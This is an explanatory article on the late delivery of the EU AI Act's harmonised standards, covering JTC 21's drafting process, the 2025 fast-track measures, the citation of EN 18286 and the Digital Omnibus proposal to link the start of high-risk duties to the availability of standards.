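# Delays to the EU AI Act's harmonised standards and the Digital Omnibus response

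## What harmonised standards do under the AI Act and how they are written

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a small number of AI practices, imposes transparency duties on some other systems and sets its most detailed rules for high-risk systems. Those rules state aims more often than methods. Harmonised standards were meant to supply the methods. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which is partly why the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026.

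An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III covers stand-alone systems with a sensitive use in one of eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that automatically matches and ranks job candidates. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Diagnostic software that needs an outside certificate as a medical device would qualify.

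Chapter III of the Act sets out the duties for high-risk AI systems. Most fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

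### What a standard adds to a legal duty

The European Commission's text of *Article 9*, for example, requires a provider to run a risk management system through the whole life of the product. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after the system is on the market, and adopt measures against the risks it has found. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are "appropriate to the intended purpose".

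Suppose the maker of the job-ranking tool finds that it ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. Article 9 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, which metric should measure it or whose judgement counts. Two careful providers, or two national authorities, could reach different answers.

A standard would reduce that leeway but not eliminate it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper by the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards need not prescribe particular measures for every system. They should, however, contain explicit requirements on the process and its outcomes, and criteria for matters such as testing whether a safeguard works. The maker of the ranking tool can therefore expect a procedure for choosing and justifying a percentage, and a list of the evidence to keep, but not a permitted percentage.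 The paper also warns that a document made up only of guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, and that a long list of overly abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

Existing international standards are not an adequate substitute for harmonised standards. The JRC found that they tend to address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act is about risks to the people a system affects. The Commission likewise says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

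### From request to presumption of conformity

Article 40 gives a standard legal effect at the end of a fairly long process. The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision addressed in this case to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrotechnical subjects respectively. They may refuse a request, but they accepted the first one on AI, M/593, in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, replaced M/593, keeping its ten subjects and aligning its content with the final Act. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027.

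CEN and CENELEC then draft the standard, vote on it and publish it. Each harmonised standard must include an annex, Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act and states which relevant requirements the standard does not cover. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be counted as covering what the other standard covers.

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows every clause of a published standard gains no legal advantage under Article 40 if the Commission has not yet cited it or has decided not to. CEN and CENELEC published the first of the AI Act standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in 2026, but publication alone gave its users no presumption of conformity.

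The presumption of conformity begins when a standard is cited. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, a high-risk system that conforms to the cited standard "shall be presumed" to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider that follows a cited standard on logging, for example, gains no presumption of conformity on human oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity.

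For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which cover risk, data, documentation, logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3, but the Commission still requested a harmonised standard for it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 40(1) unchanged but added a paragraph to Article 40(2) about further standards for AI in products already under EU law, which refers to a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3. The legal protection a cited EN 18286 would give on Article 17 is therefore less certain than the protection a cited risk management standard would give on Article 9.

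Harmonised standards are one accepted way to comply with the AI Act, but they are voluntary and a provider may choose another. The Court of Justice nonetheless treats them as more than private publications. In March 2024 it recognised an overriding public interest in their disclosure.

### Complying without a cited standard

Every high-risk system needs a technical file, and a provider that does not apply cited standards has more to explain in it. Under point 7 of the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, a provider that has applied cited standards must list them, while one that has applied none must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement and list any other standards or specifications it used. That second list could include a published but uncited standard, which would count as evidence but carry no presumption of conformity.

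For most Annex III systems, that is the only difference a standard makes. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own systems, whether or not a standard exists. The maker of the job-ranking tool therefore never needs an outside assessor. Without standards it has more work and less legal certainty, but their absence alone does not keep its product off the market.

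Biometric systems are the exception. A provider of a face recognition system, for example, may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. This includes cases where there are no standards or common specifications to apply, or where the provider has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, outside assessment is compulsory for the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead of a notified body.

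Some makers of Annex I products face a similar condition. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Article 43(3), as Parliament and Council reworded it in 2026, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements of the AI Act, so one missing standard is enough to rule it out.

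The Commission has a fallback. Article 41 allows it to write common specifications itself, which give the same presumption as a cited standard. The European Commission's text of *Article 41* sets two conditions, and both must hold. The Commission must have requested a standard and met with one of four outcomes:

- no European standards body accepted the request;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
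- they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
- they do not comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference "within a reasonable period". CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines in both requests, so the late-delivery condition is easy to show. Any dispute would be about what counts as a reasonable period when drafts are well advanced.

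The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum and put the draft common specifications through a committee procedure with the member states. Once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that Commission officials had told lawmakers they were not considering common specifications at the time. The word "mandatory" in the title is slightly too strong, since Article 41(5) allows a provider to depart from common specifications if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

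### Who writes the standards, and how long it takes

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which also run "mirror committees" to settle the national position. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, including large and small firms, researchers, consumer representatives and NGOs, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work. Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers, including in task groups, but do not draft the standards. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant who was preparing a report on the process pressed the Commission in January 2025 on the diversity of expert profiles in JTC 21 and on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC.

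A draft begins in a working group. Under CENELEC's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage*, the secretary circulates at least one working draft to the committee for comments, for between four weeks and three months. When the committee thinks the text is ready, it goes to Enquiry with the prefix prEN, and the public can comment while national standards bodies cast a first vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) gives five weeks for editing, eight for translation and twelve for the ballot, a total of 25 weeks before work on the comments starts.

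The committee then considers each comment and records its decision. The time it has depends on the target date in its project plan. Under CEN's *Formal Vote* procedure, a project is cancelled if its final draft is more than four weeks late, unless the committee can still draw on a nine-month tolerance. A harmonised standard should in principle be assessed against the legal requirements before the last vote.

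That last vote, the Formal Vote, runs for four weeks with no extensions. National standards bodies must vote without conditions and justify any vote against. Their votes carry weights based on population, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*. Three European organisations, for consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and trade unions (ETUC), may submit opinions but have no vote. If the result is positive, ratification follows one month after the result is circulated. National bodies then publish the text unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. If the result is negative, the committee can revise the draft and try a second Formal Vote, turn the text into a lesser type of document, or drop the project.

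In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC's Technical Boards, which direct the standards work, allowed AI standards to skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry. A reform described in CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* will allow something similar for all standards from early 2027, provided the committee makes no technical changes after the Enquiry.

The formal stages account for only part of the time. On CEN-CENELEC's averages for 2024, the Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request, and drafting a harmonised standard takes another 3.1 to 4.4 years. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would have been ready between mid-2026 and autumn 2027, whereas the first request set a deadline of April 2025. Many of the standards would have arrived after the Annex III duties were originally due to start, and the Commission would still have had to review them.

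### The ten subjects

The table lists each subject of the request with its main document, using the numbers and titles in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2026.

| Subject of the request | Article of the AI Act | Main document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
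| Record keeping (logging) | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
| Robustness | 15 | none among the major drafts |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286, published in 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

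Accuracy and robustness appear to get little coverage in the Luxembourg sheet, but it covers only the committee's major projects, out of 35 in development, so smaller drafts may address them. Accuracy is also hard to standardise across all kinds of system. In M/613 it means a system's ability to perform the task for which its provider designed it. Statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that, and a sensible measure for a medical scanner will not suit a CV-ranking tool.

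Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. It also required the standards on all ten subjects to form a single system, with explicit links between requirements. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity for everything in Articles 9 to 15 needs the whole set, so it must wait for the slowest draft.

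## How the standards fell behind and what was done to speed them up

### Two missed deadlines

The first request, M/593 of May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. They missed that date, and in June 2025 the Commission's replacement request, M/613, moved it to August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they missed the second deadline too. None of the requested standards had reached the Enquiry stage by then. The next fixed date is 28 February 2027, when M/613 expires.

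The August deadline was already unrealistic when the Commission adopted it. Kroet had reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Euronews, April 2025) that CEN and CENELEC expected the work to "extend into 2026". That same month ETUC, the European trade union confederation, warned of delays in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) for people following JTC 21, but still expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer. The first requested standard did not enter consultation until 30 October.

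### Why the work was late

M/593 allowed 23 months, which is well under the usual drafting time and would have been too short for almost any standard. Other sectors have also waited for standards. According to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith, the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for outside assessment of certain cybersecurity duties until standards became available in 2025.

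The Commission also sent its request before the law was final, so the drafters were working towards requirements that could still change. That probably cost them time in 2023 and 2024, but it does not explain the state of the drafts afterwards. In February 2025, seven months after the Act was published, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft. Replying to a later inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A draft could fail the review even with the law settled, because the reviewers checked, for instance, whether a requirement was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce a test.

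A more persuasive explanation is the lack of settled practice. Standards committees usually write down methods that competent engineers already use, but adamleonsmith points out that for parts of the AI Act there is no existing state of the art. Fundamental rights make this harder. The JTC 21 draft on logging defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, which can be intangible and can happen without the person's knowledge. Engineers have no test for whether a job-ranking tool has interfered with an applicant's right to equal treatment that is as familiar as testing whether a guard keeps a hand out of a machine. The order in which the drafts advanced fits this explanation. Quality management, where companies have decades of experience with standards such as ISO 9001, came first, while the drafts on bias and datasets were among the slowest.

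The poor fit of international standards caused less delay than one might expect. JTC 21 had to write its own quality management standard instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001, but it finished that standard first.

The committee's size also slowed it down. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and ETUC reported in its December newsletter that the risk management draft alone had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider points. At the same meeting, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A large committee can still have that shortage, since many people can comment on a draft that only a few are able to write. In its entry on the dataset standard, ETUC appealed for more contributions.

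Those few experts also had other work. The Commission had not requested a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but one went to Enquiry on 18 September 2025, six weeks before any of the standards it had requested.

### The September and October 2025 decisions

The Commission says it urged CEN and CENELEC to act. On 30 September 2025 their Technical Boards stopped registering new projects with no direct link to the request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through Enquiry. According to ETUC's November newsletter, a working group must in practice also finish dealing with the Enquiry comments before it can start new work.

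The Boards went further at their meeting of 14 to 16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an exceptional package of measures meant to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. The table compares these measures with the usual process.

| Step | Ordinary route | October 2025 package |
| --- | --- | --- |
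| Finishing the draft | The working group does it | A small group of already active experts does it for the six most delayed drafts |
| Review before Enquiry | The committee comments on working drafts | The working group receives the six drafts for information and final comments |
| Enquiry | Public comment and a first vote | No change |
| Enquiry comments | The committee deals with each one before the last vote | After a positive Enquiry, they wait for the next edition |
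| Formal Vote | Four weeks | None after a positive Enquiry |
| Commission review and citation | Needed for legal effect | No change |

Dropping the Formal Vote alone saves only four weeks. Publishing the text without first working through the Enquiry comments saves more. For the quality management standard, 20 weeks passed between the end of the Enquiry and the end of the final vote.

The Commission adjusted its own part of the process, and its representatives confirmed in Copenhagen that they would assess every requested standard before Enquiry. This makes sense if CEN and CENELEC may publish the Enquiry text, because a legal defect found later would either have to be fixed in the next edition or prevent the standard from being cited. The early check can also delay a draft. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, the Commission asked for so many improvements that the drafting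 team began a comprehensive rewrite.

JTC 21 adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. It had already set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks so that the main risk management standard could advance faster. It also began a technical report, which would not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard, to tell companies what the coming standards would contain. The Commission said it could also issue guidance to fill the gap.

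### Objections from the experts

The package met resistance inside the committee. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed the decision to depart from the usual consensus process and give the late drafts to selected experts. ETUC also reported concerns among working group experts.

Consensus is useful in practice because working group members who have argued over a clause for two years know why it is worded as it is and can defend it in their national standards bodies. If a small group rewrites the clause and sends it back for "final comments", the other members have much less influence over it.

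Leaving comments to the next edition carries another risk. If a reviewer notices at Enquiry that a test in the bias standard misses a common form of discrimination, the committee on the ordinary route can correct the test before the final vote. Under the package, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard with the fault in it. If the Commission then cited it, providers using the faulty test would have a presumption of conformity until a corrected edition had passed its own vote and been cited. As safeguards, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and after citation a member state or the Parliament can lodge a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the reference.

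CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They had consulted the European organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The working groups would still see each draft, the Enquiry would stay open to everyone, and JTC 21 would start preparing the next edition immediately after publication. This reply addresses the complaint about access better than the complaint about influence, because an open Enquiry is less useful to critics if their comments cannot change the text before publication. CEN's plan to introduce a similar but narrower shortcut for all standards from 2027 also weakens the claim that the measures are temporary.

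National standards bodies can still force a revision by voting against a draft they think is too flawed to publish, because the shortcut is available only after a positive Enquiry. The chair of JTC 21 also drew up an implementation plan with the leaders of the working groups and projects. ETUC reported that the plan took the experts' concerns into account but did not describe its terms.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

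A separate dispute concerned who writes the standards and how much the public may know about the process. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that a few large companies dominate their drafting, and that the Commission must therefore ensure openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

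The Commission replied in February 2026 that it did not receive the minutes and could not see who the experts worked for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on disclosure does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also did not want to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and, with them, much of the technical knowledge.

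As evidence that the experts were balanced, the Commission relied on a March 2025 questionnaire, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the charge of corporate dominance, because "independents" may include consultants, whose clients the complainant wanted to identify, and because a headcount does not measure how much time each person can spend on drafting. The Commission acknowledged that long procedures and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment.

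Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026 she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more transparency. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline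 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The complaint came three months before the October package, and the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, so the decision was not a ruling on the package.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The quality management standard is the first on any of the ten subjects to go from request to citation. Its working group unanimously agreed the text on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began the meeting that produced the package, so the new drafting group cannot have helped write it. The Enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

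CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have used the shortcut after that. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286, lists a "Formal Approval" vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The May 2026 draft on logging calls the document FprEN 18286, and the prefix "FprEN" marks texts at the Formal Vote stage. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, about a month after the vote, which is the usual interval before ratification. It is unclear whether the Enquiry vote was negative or the committee preferred to deal with the comments first, but in either case the adoption of EN 18286 is not evidence that the shortcut works.

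The Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* had greeted its publication with the words "This standard changes everything". It changes rather less than that for a provider. The Enquiry draft covers the organisation of compliance:

- who is responsible for what, and what skills they need;
- how the provider plans, tests and documents a system over its life cycle;
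- how it controls suppliers and later changes to the system;
- how it monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents.

An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect. Providers can add the requirements to a management system they already run, such as a medical device maker's system under ISO 13485.

The maker of the job-ranking tool would learn from EN 18286 that it needs a procedure for testing the tool and a person responsible for it, but would not find a detailed method for deciding whether the gap between men and women is acceptable. The separate standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still missing.

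### The other drafts

EN 18286 is the only standard in the set with a confirmed final vote. In late October 2026 the European Parliament still described all the others as under development. The table gives the plans ETUC reported in December 2025 and the confirmed Enquiry dates. Drafts marked "unconfirmed" may have entered Enquiry during 2026.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Actual start of Enquiry | Latest detailed status |
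| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December, then Enquiry | Unconfirmed | Still unfinished in May 2026, when the logging draft cited it |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry on 23 January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | Publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Enquiry on 11 February 2026, then on accuracy and robustness | Unconfirmed | New subject by July 2026 |
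| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | New version by Christmas, comments settled by the end of January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Full rewrite after the Commission's review |
| prEN 18283, bias | Working draft by early 2026 | Unconfirmed | In preparation in December 2025 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | Unconfirmed | In preparation in December 2025, short of contributions |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Editorial team restarted in late 2025 |

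The new calendar slipped quickly, as the logging draft shows. The draft entered Enquiry four months later than planned, and more than 15 months after the due date of 12 February 2025 given in its CEN catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The version planned for January covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May draft covered only logging. The July 2026 data sheet from Portail Qualité lists transparency and oversight as separate parts, while the part once meant for accuracy and robustness now covers neither.

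Even if the logging standard were finished, providers could not follow every clause until the drafts it relies on were settled too. Its requirements incorporate parts of three other documents, including the risk management standard and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, both of which were still drafts in May 2026. A delay to the risk management standard therefore also delays full use of the logging standard.

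Even with the shortcut, a draft that entered Enquiry after about 8 October cannot meet the target of the fourth quarter of 2026, because the twelve-week ballot would not close before the end of the year. The logging draft entered in time. If its Enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote, which would be the first test of the October package. The planned publication date of 30 May 2027 suggests that they were not counting on this.

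A published standard must also be cited before it gains legal effect. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted on the last day of 2026 would gain legal effect around the start of April 2027, after the standardisation request, M/613, has expired. Unless the Commission extends or replaces that request, CEN and CENELEC could deliver some of the standards after it lapses.

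## The Commission's proposal to start high-risk duties when standards are ready

The Commission first responded to the late standards by offering guidance. In April 2025, after CEN and CENELEC had said that their work would run into 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to help providers comply. As Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*, Regnier also said that providers could develop high-risk systems without the standards, which were not mandatory, but that standards would make compliance much easier. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

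### Calls to stop the clock

Poland suggested a pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Poland had in mind a "stop the clock" law like the one the EU had used to postpone its rules on corporate sustainability. That month the Commission said it was open to a pause if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

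On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" while guidelines and standards were still in development. The request covered the high-risk duties and also the rules for general-purpose AI models, which were due to start the following month. Regnier rejected it the next day, saying in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause" because the law set legal deadlines.

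The Commission's position was less absolute by September. Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee on 22 September that the Commission was not considering an "overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). That left room to postpone part of the Act. On 16 September the Commission had opened a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital laws, which ran until 14 October and received just over 500 responses.

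The high-risk rules were the most debated AI topic in those responses, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Most businesses wanted a later start but disagreed about its form. Some asked for a grace period of about a year without penalties. Others wanted the duties to start only after the standards had been adopted and published, with suggested delays of 6 to 24 months, and some preferred separate timetables for each sector. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a position paper for European AI companies dated the last day of the call, argued that the standards were unlikely to be fully available in time. Almost all the NGOs that responded and some standards bodies opposed a delay, arguing that it would discourage companies that were about to invest in compliance. Companies and business associations sent 63% of the responses and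 NGOs 9%, so the level of support for a delay partly reflects who responded.

The Commission also had limited figures on cost. In September it surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question on standards, 20% expected their compliance costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and another 26.67% expected an increase of 20 to 50%. Those percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so the first group was three or six companies. The Commission's original impact assessment estimated a maximum compliance cost of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, before any verification costs. An 80% increase would add €8,000, which would burden a start-up but give a large company little reason to stay off the market.

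### How the trigger would have worked

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), COM(2025) 836, followed on 19 November. It contained 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act, on subjects from staff training to the powers of the Commission's AI Office. The Commission said it wanted to change the start of the high-risk duties mainly because standards, guidance and other compliance tools were late, and because many member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. It argued that starting on time would make compliance much more expensive.

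The high-risk duties would begin after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" with Chapter III were available. They would apply six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, 16 and 12 months after their original start dates.

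Take the maker of the job-ranking tool, which is an Annex III system, and three invented dates for the Commission's decision.

| Date of decision | Six months later | Duties start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

In the last case, the latest start date arrives first, so the decision has no effect on the job-ranking tool. Any decision after 2 June 2027, six months before the latest start date, would have changed nothing for Annex III systems. For Annex I systems, the cutoff is 2 August 2027. A decision on 1 July 2027 would therefore not have changed the start date for the job-ranking tool, but it would have brought forward the duties for diagnostic software by a month, to 1 July 2028.

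The start date also determined which products could avoid the duties. Under the proposal, a system already on the market when the duties began would have to comply only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the company had first sold its ranking tool to private employers on 1 October 2027, the tool would have had to comply from the first sale under either of the first two decision dates. Under the third, the company could have kept selling the same design without complying.

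Until the start date, no system would legally have been high-risk, because the proposal also suspended the rules that define the category. The Commission confirmed this to national delegations on 15 December 2025, in the slides for its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). This would also have limited provisions outside the suspended sections. Article 86 of the Act, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but a rejected job applicant could not have used it while the tool that ranked applicants did not count as high-risk.

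### What counted as adequate support

The proposed article did not define "adequate measures". Under Recital 22, in the explanatory text before the articles, these "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The recital did not require any particular one of them. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's summary, described the trigger as a decision that adequate harmonised standards were in place, but the Commission could also have acted on guidelines alone.

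Guidelines give providers no presumption of conformity, and a face recognition company that followed them fully would still need an outside assessor.

The Commission alone would have judged whether the support was adequate. When delegations asked for its criteria, it referred to recital 22 and to its two standardisation requests, which in its view covered every aspect on which providers needed support. It also planned to issue guidelines in place of the most delayed standards. The slides did not specify a minimum number of standards or how good the guidelines would have to be.

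A single decision would also have started the whole set of duties, so the Commission could not have started the quality management duty when that standard was ready and left the rest for later. Neither the article nor the recital made the decision depend on whether national authorities and notified bodies were ready, although their lateness was one of the Commission's reasons for the proposal. The Commission could therefore have confirmed that support was adequate while a company that needed a notified body still had none to go to.

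### What it would have done with the standards of 2026

In December 2025 an early start still looked possible. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, an analysis by the law firm MoFo, cited communications from JTC 21 indicating that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026. If the standards had been ready that month and the Commission had acted immediately, the Annex III duties would have begun in June 2027.

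By December 2026 the Commission had cited only EN 18286, on quality management. If it had required cited standards for all ten subjects, the trigger would almost certainly have come too late to start the duties before the latest start dates. The logging standard is due on 30 May 2027. If the Commission cited it as quickly as EN 18286, it would gain legal effect around the end of August, after the turning points for both kinds of system. Parliament and Council kept the two latest start dates when they dropped the trigger, and the law firm Paul Weiss notes that these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

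The trigger could have started the duties earlier only if the Commission had accepted guidelines in place of most of the standards. For example, a decision on 5 December 2026 would have made the Annex III duties apply from 5 June 2027, about six months before the date now in force. Such a decision would have been hard to defend with only one standard cited across the ten subjects. The Commission had told delegations only that it aimed to publish its bridging guidelines "well ahead of" December 2027, and its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July 2026.

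### The case for the link

The main argument for the link was that companies should not have to meet a duty before they have the means to. William Fry presented the link as a way to prevent a "compliance gap" in which the law applies but the technical standards do not exist. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, likewise pointed to missing standards and guidance in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) and wanted legislators to deal with the timing first.

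The best argument against the delay came from the Commission itself, which said in April 2025 that standards were voluntary. In December, delegations asked what would happen if the standards were still missing on 2 December 2027. The Commission answered that providers could comply without them and that guidelines would bridge the gap. The same answer seems to apply to August 2026, except that the guidelines were not ready then either. The case for delay is stronger for biometric systems and some Annex I products, whose makers need standards or common specifications to avoid outside assessment.

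The link protected companies from a compliance gap only until the latest start dates, after which the duties would apply with or without support. Legally, the proposal postponed the duties to fixed dates and gave the Commission the power to end the postponement early.

That power was the second argument for the link. When asked why it had not simply moved the dates, the Commission said the existing timetable had shown how badly a date chosen in advance can match the time implementation takes. Unlike a fixed date, the link would allow the duties to start early if the standards came early, so job applicants would not have to wait until December 2027 for protection that companies could already provide. The Commission did not compare the link with alternatives in a formal impact assessment. It said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, although its staff document described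 three kinds of delay that businesses had proposed.

### The case against it

The most common objection was that nobody would know when the high-risk duties would start. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the date a "moving target" for businesses. The EU's data protection authorities asked whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission replied that the latest possible start dates made the timetable predictable, that it would report regularly on the progress of standards and guidelines, and that companies would know by 2 June 2027 whether an earlier start was still possible.

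This reply is only partly convincing. A company knew the latest date its duties could start, but to build a testing procedure and train staff in time, it needed to know the earliest. It could count on only six months' notice. A company that prepared for an early start would have gained little from the postponement, while one that planned for the latest date might have had to rush. William Fry advised its clients to keep working on compliance, partly because the proposal might not pass at all.

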